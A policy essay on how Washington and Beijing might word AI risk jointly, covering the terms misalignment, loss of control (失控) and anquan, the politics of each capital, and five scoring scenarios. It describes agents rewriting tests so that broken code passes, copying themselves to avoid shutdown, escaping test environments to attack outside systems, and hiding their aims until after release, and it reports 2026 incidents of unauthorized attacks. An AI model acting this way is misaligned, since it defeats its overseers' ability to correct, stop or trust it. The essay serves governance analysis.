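# How to describe AI control risk in words both Washington and Beijing can accept

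## The problem a shared wording has to solve

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest AI models, and their governments have been discussing the dangers of AI since May 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping have met three times since then, and AI came up each time. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, through which each government can warn the other when something goes wrong with an AI system.

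Washington and Beijing have been much vaguer about what the danger is. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what one side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Yet fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a collection of public statements from both countries, had already found that experts on the two sides seemed to understand some of the concrete hazards in the same way.

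A leader who signs a statement about AI must then defend it at home, and the sentence that describes a danger most exactly may be the hardest to defend. Framing is the choice of words that decides which dangers a statement or agreement is about. Political cost is what a government expects to lose, at home or against its rival, by agreeing to a wording. A framing can have a low political cost because it is well drafted, or because it leaves out the danger that made people want an agreement in the first place.

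### Misalignment, loss of control, misuse and accident

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users meant it to have. Suppose a company tells a programming agent (an AI system that uses other software to carry out tasks on its own) to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. It has competently pursued the wrong aim, even though no component failed and no outsider interfered.

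Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, an operator might order an agent to stop, then discover that it has already copied itself to rented computers the operator cannot reach.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write ten thousand convincing letters to pensioners. The model does what its user wants. In an accident, an error causes harm that nobody intended. For example, a hospital's AI system might misread "1.0" as "10" and recommend ten times the right dose.

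A system is misaligned if it pursues the wrong goals, but people have lost control of it only if they can no longer stop or correct it. The agent that rewrote its tests is misaligned, but its owner can switch it off in a minute. Outsiders find it harder to tell misalignment from an accident, because the damage may look the same and only someone with access to the system can find out why it acted as it did. A foreign government may not even be able to rule out an attack. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate strike.

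These categories also differ in whom they embarrass, which matters when drafting a joint text. Misuse can be blamed on someone both governments already dislike, but misalignment embarrasses the system's developer and, indirectly, the government that let the developer proceed. The list of topics in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), reflects this difference. The commentary proposes that the two governments start with three risks: offensive hacking; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and reliability failures, such as defective code or mistaken recommendations that damage critical infrastructure. The list does not include systems with aims of their own, though alignment appears among the proposed remedies.

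### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese usually uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking engineers tend to use "safety" when a system might do harm through a fault or mishap, such as a car's brakes failing, and "security" when an adversary might attack it, such as a thief opening the car by radio. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal addressed to Chinese computer scientists and engineers, criticizes their long-standing practice of translating both words as anquan, which gives AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and functional safety the same root in Chinese. It proposes keeping anquan for safety and adopting anbao (安保), already used in diplomacy and public administration, for security. The paper describes this proposal as somewhat uncomfortable, which suggests that the older usage is well settled.

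Official Chinese documents translate anquan as both "safety" and "security". The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, issued in September 2024 by TC260, China's national committee for information-security standards, uses "safety" in its English title, but its first principle is "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". The institutions that work on safety and security also overlap. China's national emergency response team for computer networks developed the framework's second version with AI institutions, research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An American official who asks to meet the people behind China's AI safety framework may therefore meet specialists in network security.

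This has advantages for a drafter. "AI safety" in the English text and 人工智能安全 in the Chinese one make a matching pair, and each government can find its own priorities in its own version. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity: wording left vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can both sign it. The Chinese word may also give AI hazards some of the political importance that national security has in China. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy language, starts from the hypothesis that anquan joins technical safety to national security in Chinese documents, in a political system that treats development and security as inseparable. That is a prediction, but TC260's first principle, which includes "equal emphasis on development and security", lends it some support. A loose term can also come to cover new dangers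 without an announced change of policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has argued that the Chinese term for AI safety has begun to cover some of the existential risks that worry people abroad.

The same looseness also causes harm. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* reports that Chinese AI security standards call for suspending users who try to generate "illegal, unhealthy information", and Chinese discussion of AI hazards extends to text that might incite people to subvert the state. No American administration could easily agree to that. China Media Project's *how china sees ai safety* (2025) cites Sheehan's argument warily and describes an "imagined convergence". Its example is an AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and released in Chinese and English.

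Sheehan and the China Media Project may both be right, because a word can grow to include loss of control and still include censorship. The two governments could sign a text containing that word with different meanings in mind, and the trouble would come later, when somebody invoked the text. If they promised to test their models for "safety", a Chinese regulator could report tests for forbidden political content and claim in good faith to have kept the promise. American negotiators could make the opposite mistake and suspect, on hearing "security", that the conversation was really about espionage.

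Chinese official framing offers a way to rely less on the word anquan. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the core of the framework as a pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures. A joint text that named both the feared event and its remedy would depend much less on what anquan means. It would also be harder to sign, since naming the event leaves less room for reinterpretation. Xiao Qian's list of feasible topics for the two governments includes a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, so at least some Chinese specialists see the gap as unresolved.

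### What each capital stands to lose

Washington fears that a wording will look like a concession in the race with China, or like an admission that AI needs regulation at home. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. On the day he received Xi in September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a hint that he would go on opposing guardrails. In Shenzhen in November he warned again that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Even Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the talks, came home from Shenzhen saying that US laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that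 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Some members of Congress also want tougher limits on the chips that China can buy or rent, and the American side kept chip export controls out of its September proposal for incident alerts, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The easiest wording for Washington to accept is therefore one that places no new demands on American laboratories and leaves chips alone. Washington has moved a little, however. In November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, a subject close to regulation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

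Beijing fears a slower AI industry and rules written in America. TC260 makes the innovative development of AI a priority in its framework, and Chinese officials have complained that American export controls on chips already hold their companies back. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it to the public. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first saw hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. Beijing then worried that American firms would own powerful hacking tools that China could not obtain, while Chinese telecoms and logistics remained exposed to them. In Lee's account, that gives Beijing a real motive to agree on practices against misuse, but Beijing also sees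 AI agents as a chance to leap ahead and will probably pursue guardrails and faster deployment together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the experts in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, says China would not let itself be absorbed into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Nearly all of China's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any pressure to restrict such models as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese competitiveness.

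Objections in both capitals are mostly to what a sentence might later oblige the government to do. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the talks, and American specialists disagree about that. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think that asks too much of the present talks. They want the two sides to exchange technical practices without trading concessions, and to leave red lines for later, if trust grows. The two governments would have reason to dispute every noun in the agreements McGuire wants, but a vague phrase would do little damage in a technical exchange because nobody would rely on it.

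### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The public record of the two governments' talks on AI is short.

- May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials meet to discuss AI, chiefly its military uses.
- November 2024: President Joe Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which Bessent presents as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors.
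- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: the two governments agree on the terms of the dialogue and on the incident channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi calls for joint work against AI's "safety risks", and Bessent reports an agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Geneva talks stalled because the two delegations had different expertise. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation moved from AI risks to politics and trade. The two sides then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years, apart from whatever preparation the nuclear statement required. Their account is American, and staffing may have been a symptom as much as a cause. A government will send engineers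 if it sees AI risk as an engineering problem, and diplomats if it sees AI risk as a matter of national security and standing. Sending diplomats is a natural choice for Beijing because anquan means both safety and security.

The same mismatch could return. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander passed on a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, to the first meeting of the new dialogue. In September the two governments held a first exchange on AI, which China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It took place within their trade consultations, even though trade had diverted the Geneva talks.

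According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the September summit produced no major breakthrough, although some analysts valued the working-level contacts it set up. The official Chinese texts are brief. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) has two sentences on the dialogue and the channel, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has a single sentence on AI in its account of Shenzhen, between drug enforcement and Taiwan. Because the texts are so short, the choice of each word matters a lot. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

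### Five test cases and a rule for scoring

It is hard to compare general phrases until someone applies them to an event. Five short scenarios serve that purpose here.

- Case A: Criminals steal a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, and use it to attack a hospital.
- Case B: An agent under test leaves its test environment and attacks outside systems, though nobody asked it to.
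- Case C: A model behaves well in every test before release and differently afterwards.
- Case D: A laboratory's models do most of its AI research and pass flaws on to their successors, before any release.
- Case E: An officer approves each recommendation of a military AI system but cannot check them.

Case A is plain misuse, and any framing that mentions criminals or terrorists should cover it. Case B involves misalignment in its most visible form, with a victim outside the laboratory who may live in the other country. Case C is harder because the usual precaution, a test before release, found nothing. The model may have concealed its aims, or it may have met conditions its testers never tried. The scenario leaves this open because a government that noticed the change would probably not know either.

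Case D involves no user, victim or release. It takes place entirely within internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, so a foreign government would have no event to observe. Case E need not involve misalignment. The officer has the formal power to refuse a recommendation, but that power is of very little use without a way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

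A wording covers a case if, read plainly, it gives a government a reason to do at least one of four things: talk, warn, test or restrict. Talking means putting the matter on the agenda of a meeting, warning means telling the other government about a particular event, testing means examining a system or having someone else examine it, and restricting means limiting what a developer or user may do. "Read plainly" means as an official without technical training would understand the words, without relying on what the drafters privately hoped they would mean.

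At the White House in September, for example, Xi said the two countries can "develop and manage AI for good". On its own, the phrase covers none of the five cases, because an official couldn't use it to decide whether a particular event required a response. A promise to stop criminals from attacking hospitals with AI would cover only case A.

The scoring is this reference's own, and neither government uses it. Another reader could apply the rule more generously, especially to cases C and D, where the score depends heavily on how broadly one reads a word like "risk". A score also measures only what the wording gives a government reason to do, which the government may still choose not to do. Where the English and Chinese versions of a text diverge, as they easily can over the word anquan, a case may be covered in one capital but not the other.

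## Naming loss of control outright

The most direct statement the two governments could sign would admit that people may lose control of an AI system. Supporters of other wordings think Washington, Beijing or both would give up too much by signing it. They may be right, but they seldom test that belief, and "loss of control" means several things to the people who would have to sign.

### Who already uses the words

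In late April 2026, three weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, three Americans travelled to China to argue that both countries should worry about losing control of AI. They were Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a retired FBI agent and former White House official; Mark Beall, who was the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; and Karson Elmgren, who studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They spoke at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes "common cause" on such risks as a strategic choice, not a concession. The three came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue, though they name no Chinese official who took up their term.

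Kelly also brought a method for noticing loss of control early. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. Intelligence services list what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watch for those steps, and the paper applies the same method to AI. Its seven warning signs include deceiving operators, avoiding shutdown, acquiring outside resources without permission and drifting away from earlier good behavior. Its scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, through Level 1, where the signs appear only in research, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. An official who finds an AI catastrophe far-fetched could still agree to watch for the signs.

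Even the Institute for Security and Technology softens the term. In its *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that loss of control today "isn't about robots taking over" and describes a gradual erosion of human oversight instead. This definition is easier to accept, but it is also broader, covering both a model that withholds a fact from its user and a model that nobody can switch off. Events in the summer of 2026 made the gradual version more believable. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and others under test at the UK AI Security Institute, attacked real systems without anyone's authorization. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identifies several of the warning signs together in these incidents.

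Scientists from both countries have been at least as blunt. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, began in 2023. Participants who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for humanity. One of the Chinese participants, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

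Chinese foreign-policy specialists are a little more guarded. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. "Catastrophic" is broader than "loss of control", since it also covers a terrorist using an engineered virus. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, came closer to naming the risk plainly in an essay published on the first day of the May summit. They warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective framework. Neither Fu nor the think tank was stating government policy.

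### 失控 in Chinese official texts

The Chinese for "loss of control" is 失控 (shikong), an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. It has quickly entered official language. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, added a principle of trustworthy application and the prevention of 失控. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

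The framework vividly describes how humans might lose control of AI. In the passage reproduced in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, until it competes with humanity for control. The framework proposes that developers regularly test their models for signs of potential loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also points to circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

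Elsewhere, however, the same framework lists the risk of 失控 over the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this case, a chatbot has learned too much from its training data, and extremists use it to design a weapon. This is misuse, because the model follows its user's instructions throughout. An American who assumed that "loss of control" in the framework always meant AI that disobeys people would misread part of it.

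The framework is better evidence of official concern than a speech meant for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and they expect China to turn it into technical standards faster than the United States would. But they also point out that the framework is not binding, that it covers nearly thirty risks, and that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far.

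The most senior leader to use the word is Xi Jinping, in his July 2026 address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控 in the Chinese). MIRI presents the line as a warning that AI could escape human control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, after a more general warning about future technologies in January, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as foreign specialists understand it. She sees the strongest hint of such concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

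Arcesati's caution seems justified. Xi did not say what kind of system might escape, how it might escape or which companies were building such systems, and Chinese officials generally avoid those details. According to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, they also say little about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and prefer to talk about practical applications. They do not readily adopt the phrase "existential risk" either. In an essay published by Tsinghua CISS, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University treats the phrase as an American framing that draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes American companies indispensable partners in controlling them. "Loss of control" has less of that association, perhaps because the Chinese term, 失控, was already an ordinary word.

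### "Loss of control" in American official texts

In Washington, the term is more common in legislation than in White House language. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate AI systems for dangers that include a "loss-of-control scenario". As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarize it, the bill's definition covers systems that subvert shutdown, pursue goals their designers did not intend, act contrary to an instruction, or act beyond their intended scope. Read literally, the last criterion could include a customer-service chatbot that starts giving tax advice.

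Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, notes that a California AI law, Senate Bill 53, also uses the term "loss of control". Apollo complains that lawmakers have to act without a shared, usable definition. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, defines the term more narrowly than the California law does. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, reserves it for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

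The executive branch addresses loss of control indirectly. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025, calls for research on "AI control systems" and on how models work internally, chiefly because the armed forces need predictable systems. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute in June 2025, it told the new center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Still, Kelly and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Bessent that described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. Such monitoring does not require the administration to endorse a written statement about those risks.

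### Trump's objection, in two versions

Trump has not denied that AI is dangerous, but he treats the danger as small and already under control. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, recounts that in a post before Xi's September visit, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and presented his own leadership and regulatory authority as enough protection. Trump also rejected calls to slow frontier model development, although his administration has set up a nominally voluntary pre-release review.

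Trump's clearest statement came on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", where "SI" is his name for AI. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a report in Turkish, has "globalist" where IANS has "robust". A pool reporter may have misheard, but the difference matters. A president who opposes globalist regulation might accept American rules, or a bilateral text that creates no international body, whereas opposing any robust regulation rules out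 much more.

Both versions include an objection to attempts to control the technology. Trump plainly meant regulators controlling the industry, whereas a joint text about loss of control would mean operators controlling their machines. Still, an American negotiator would have to bring a document full of the word "control" to a president who had just spoken against control in public.

When Xi met Trump the same day, he spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is the positive counterpart of the phrase he had used in Shanghai, and it doesn't imply that anyone has lost control.

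### What the glossary project found

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held unofficial "Track 2" talks on AI and national security since 2019, with fourteen rounds by June 2026. The two teams decided early on that they needed to understand each other's terms, so each wrote its own glossary. Neither side signed the other's definitions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the *News Times* that the participants had reached no consensus on fundamental terms, including "loss of control."

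Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since extended, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. It lists misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. In the Chinese entry, the military-law scholar Li Qiang notes that Chinese literature has no established definition. Li proposes that loss of control means either that the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended or that people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

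The "or" makes Li's definition considerably broader than the American one. The programming agent that rewrote its tests counts as a loss of control under the first half of Li's definition, because it did not do what its owner intended, but not under the American definition, because its owner can still switch it off. Misalignment is therefore a form of loss of control under the Chinese definition and a possible cause of it under the American one. On this reading, if the two governments promised to warn each other of every loss of control, China could have to give many more warnings than the United States.

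Li also suggests applying to AI systems, by analogy, two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays or equips the group and also helps to organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. In case B, where an agent leaves its test environment and attacks outsiders, the laboratory would have had overall control of the agent but not effective control of the attack. The victim's lawyers would therefore prefer the first test and the laboratory's lawyers the second, which is one reason a government might hesitate to admit a loss of control in writing.

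Military usage adds further meanings. The American glossary has a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which covers both a technical failure that sets off a chain reaction governments cannot quickly stop and a crisis in which governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate it. A Chinese speaker could use 失控 for either of these, or for an AI system that does not follow instructions.

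| What "loss of control" may mean | Example | Who would have to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon malfunctions | A software defect makes an automated air-defense battery fire at airliners | Weapons engineers |
| An operator loses command | Jamming cuts the radio link to a group of drones, which carry on with their last orders | The armed forces |
| A system resists correction | An agent ordered to stop copies itself to another computer first | AI developers |
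| Dangerous knowledge gets out | Extremists learn from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent | AI developers and the police |

Only the third row necessarily involves misalignment. Two delegations could discuss "loss of control" for a day, one meaning the second row and the other the third, and then assign quite different specialists to follow up. Dong Ting, who took part in the talks, told China Daily that the purpose went beyond agreeing on definitions to understanding "why we define things differently". That is a reasonable aim for scholars, but officials deciding whether to send a warning need to settle what the term means sooner.

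Some Chinese scholars already distinguish these meanings. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, a contributor to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), classes loss of control over advanced systems as a technical risk and terrorist use as a risk of application. A joint text could adopt that division without embarrassing anyone, and doing so would remove the fourth row of the table.

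### Are the plain words too costly?

The case for using a milder phrase instead rests on three premises:

1. At least one of the two governments finds the plain words too costly to sign.
2. A substitute keeps most of their content.
3. The two governments can sign the substitute sooner.

If all three claims are true, drafters should use the substitute. The second and third depend on which substitute they choose. The first concerns only the plain words, and the evidence for it is weaker than its supporters think.

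Beijing has already overcome most of the domestic difficulty of naming loss of control (失控). Xi has used the term in a public speech, and a committee under the country's internet regulator has made preventing loss of control a principle. Both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase is clumsy, but it is more specific about misalignment than anything Trump and Xi have agreed to since.

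Beijing still fears how Washington might use the words. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports continued talks, says in the *News Times* article that many Chinese security scholars regard American safety proposals as a trap to slow China down, and cite Trump's deregulation at home as proof. A text on loss of control drafted in Washington would meet that suspicion however it was worded, but Chinese officials would find it much harder to reject one that quoted Xi's Shanghai speech.

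Naming loss of control outright does carry political risk in Washington, but the risk seems to come from objections to regulation more than from the idea that machines might escape. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together in April 2026 for a forum on the existential threat of AI, Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Within weeks Bessent was presenting AI talks with China as one of the main achievements of the Beijing summit. Outside the administration, plain talk of losing control of AI is now ordinary political language. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, used it before the September summit, and Hawley's name on the Senate bill shows that a Republican can use it too.

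The summer's incidents made the danger easier to mention, because an official could now point to an event instead of a forecast. But most of the models Welch lists as having acted outside the limits of their tests came from American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a joint sentence on loss of control might read as an admission about American laboratories. The list also includes Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Beijing could not have signed as if the problem were only American.

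The first premise therefore holds for a promise to regulate frontier models because people may lose control of them, which Trump would almost certainly refuse. It is much less clear that he would refuse a sentence that named the danger and committed the two governments only to tell each other about it. Neither government has publicly rejected such a sentence, and people who say the plain words can't be signed are inferring that from speeches about regulation.

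### Scoring the plain wording

If the two governments agreed to "work together to prevent loss of control of AI systems", an official without technical training would read the phrase as covering cases B, C and D, but not A and E.

Case B, the agent that attacks outside systems, is the easiest. Nobody asked for the attack, and the official would have reason to talk and to warn. A laboratory might object that it never lost control because it switched the agent off within the hour, which has some force under the American definition but none under the Chinese one.

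In case C, where a model changes its behavior after release, the official could not say whether anyone had lost control. But a government that wants to prevent such a loss has a reason to keep testing models after release, which is close to what Framework 2.0 calls for developers to do. The phrase also covers case D, where models pass flaws on to their successors inside a laboratory, because it does not require a victim, a user or a public release. A government would have reason to ask about internal deployment and to have those models examined, though it would have little to warn about without a visible event.

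Case A fails because the thieves who attack the hospital control the model. A Chinese official might score it differently, since Framework 2.0 uses 失控 for dangerous knowledge that reaches extremists, and a stolen model is a similar case. Case E fails more narrowly. The officer cannot check the recommendations he approves, but he can still refuse them, so most people would say he is in control. The Brookings definition, which depends on whether humans can oversee the system, would cover him, but an official who reads only the phrase would not see that definition.

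## Risk from non-state actors and other third parties

A promise to prevent loss of control would not cover criminals who steal a frontier model and use it to attack a hospital, because the criminals would still control the model. The wording the Trump administration used when it reopened talks in May 2026 covers such criminals but not loss of control over the model itself.

### Bessent's protocol

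On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Bessent announced that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Before the trip, Treasury officials had spoken of cooperating on "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan noted in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*. Officials' immediate worry was that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, and the Treasury was helping the eleven largest American banks repair their software, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

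Bessent's sentence is about possession of a model, which a gang can get by stealing it, downloading it if the developer has published it, or paying for a subscription. Bessent did not say which of these the protocol would stop. A protocol against theft would require laboratories to improve their security. Stopping all three would also mean ending the free release of powerful models and running a background check on every subscriber.

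So far only the American side has used the phrase, and only in speech. *China-US launch AI dialogue* notes that the Chinese announcement of the dialogue gave no details of its scope. In September both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither description, as given in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions non-state actors. Still, Beijing seems comfortable with the idea. The chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July urged countries to work together to stop terrorists, extremists and international crime rings from abusing AI, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

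### Why the wording is cheap

Describing AI risk as a threat from non-state actors and other third parties puts Washington and Beijing on the same side, whereas most statements about AI risk set them against each other or accuse both. Neither government has to admit a fault in its own country's systems. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes how Bessent moved the subject away from military and intelligence rivalry and toward a "mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat". Kyle Chan of Brookings, in the interview with Ryan Hass, adds that such cooperation requires neither broad trust nor any compromise on national interests.

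The danger itself is also uncontroversial. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, observes that almost no government disputes the risk of AI helping a terrorist to design a pathogen, while systems that their operators cannot control remain the most debated risk on its list. Officials already have ministries, laws and a vocabulary for dealing with terrorists and smugglers, and the two countries have cooperated, to a limited degree, against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

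No choice of words will remove distrust of China, however. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks, the Republican James Lankford approved, but the Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was trustworthy and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Blumenthal had co-sponsored the bill on loss-of-control scenarios, so discomfort with the subject of AI risk can hardly explain his answer.

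Bessent also made the idea harder for Beijing to accept by the way he promoted it at home. He told CNBC that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and he promised to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and then take them to the rest of the world. The Fudan analysts took that as an ambition to set global norms. A Chinese official could accept the sentence about non-state actors and still object to what he said around it.

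Risk from non-state actors is easy for both governments to discuss only because it leaves states out, so neither has to talk about its own hackers. But the boundary between state and non-state actors is less clear than it looks. The same contractor may break into foreign networks for a ministry during the day and for his own profit at night. An agreement about non-state actors would give each government a reason to ask about the other's contractors, and the other a reason to dispute whether a given intrusion was private or state work.

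### The Brookings–Tsinghua paper

The two teams whose glossaries had left "loss of control" unsettled found this subject much easier. In January 2026 they published a collection of four essays. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* set out the problem and some remedies, building on remarks by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, at the teams' Track 2 dialogue. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings and two members of the Chinese delegation, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, then wrote responses. The collection contains no experiments or joint statement, so its shared findings are the points on which the essays agree.

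The authors agree that advanced AI gives individuals and small groups abilities that only states or large organizations used to have. Chan calls this "malicious uplift" and gives seven examples, from automated hacking and personalized fraud to cheap drones that find their own targets. Chan worries most about biological weapons, because a model could guide a non-expert through buying the materials and making the agent. The authors also agree that the United States and China have a special responsibility, because those two countries build most of the leading models.

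Chan and Zheng's strongest shared argument for joint action is that malicious users can choose whichever country's models have weaker safeguards. If American models refuse to help design a toxin and Chinese models do not, a poisoner can use a Chinese model, and the American refusal protects nobody, including Americans. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage", and Zheng makes the same point about "security arbitrage". It gives each government a selfish interest in the other's safeguards, which is rare in US-China relations.

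Chan recommends three things:

- common safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what they will produce about hacking, chemistry and biology;
- an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse models, with examples of what they typed and what they seemed to want;
- emergency lines between the governments, for instance for an attack that a criminal group has disguised to look as if it came from the other country.

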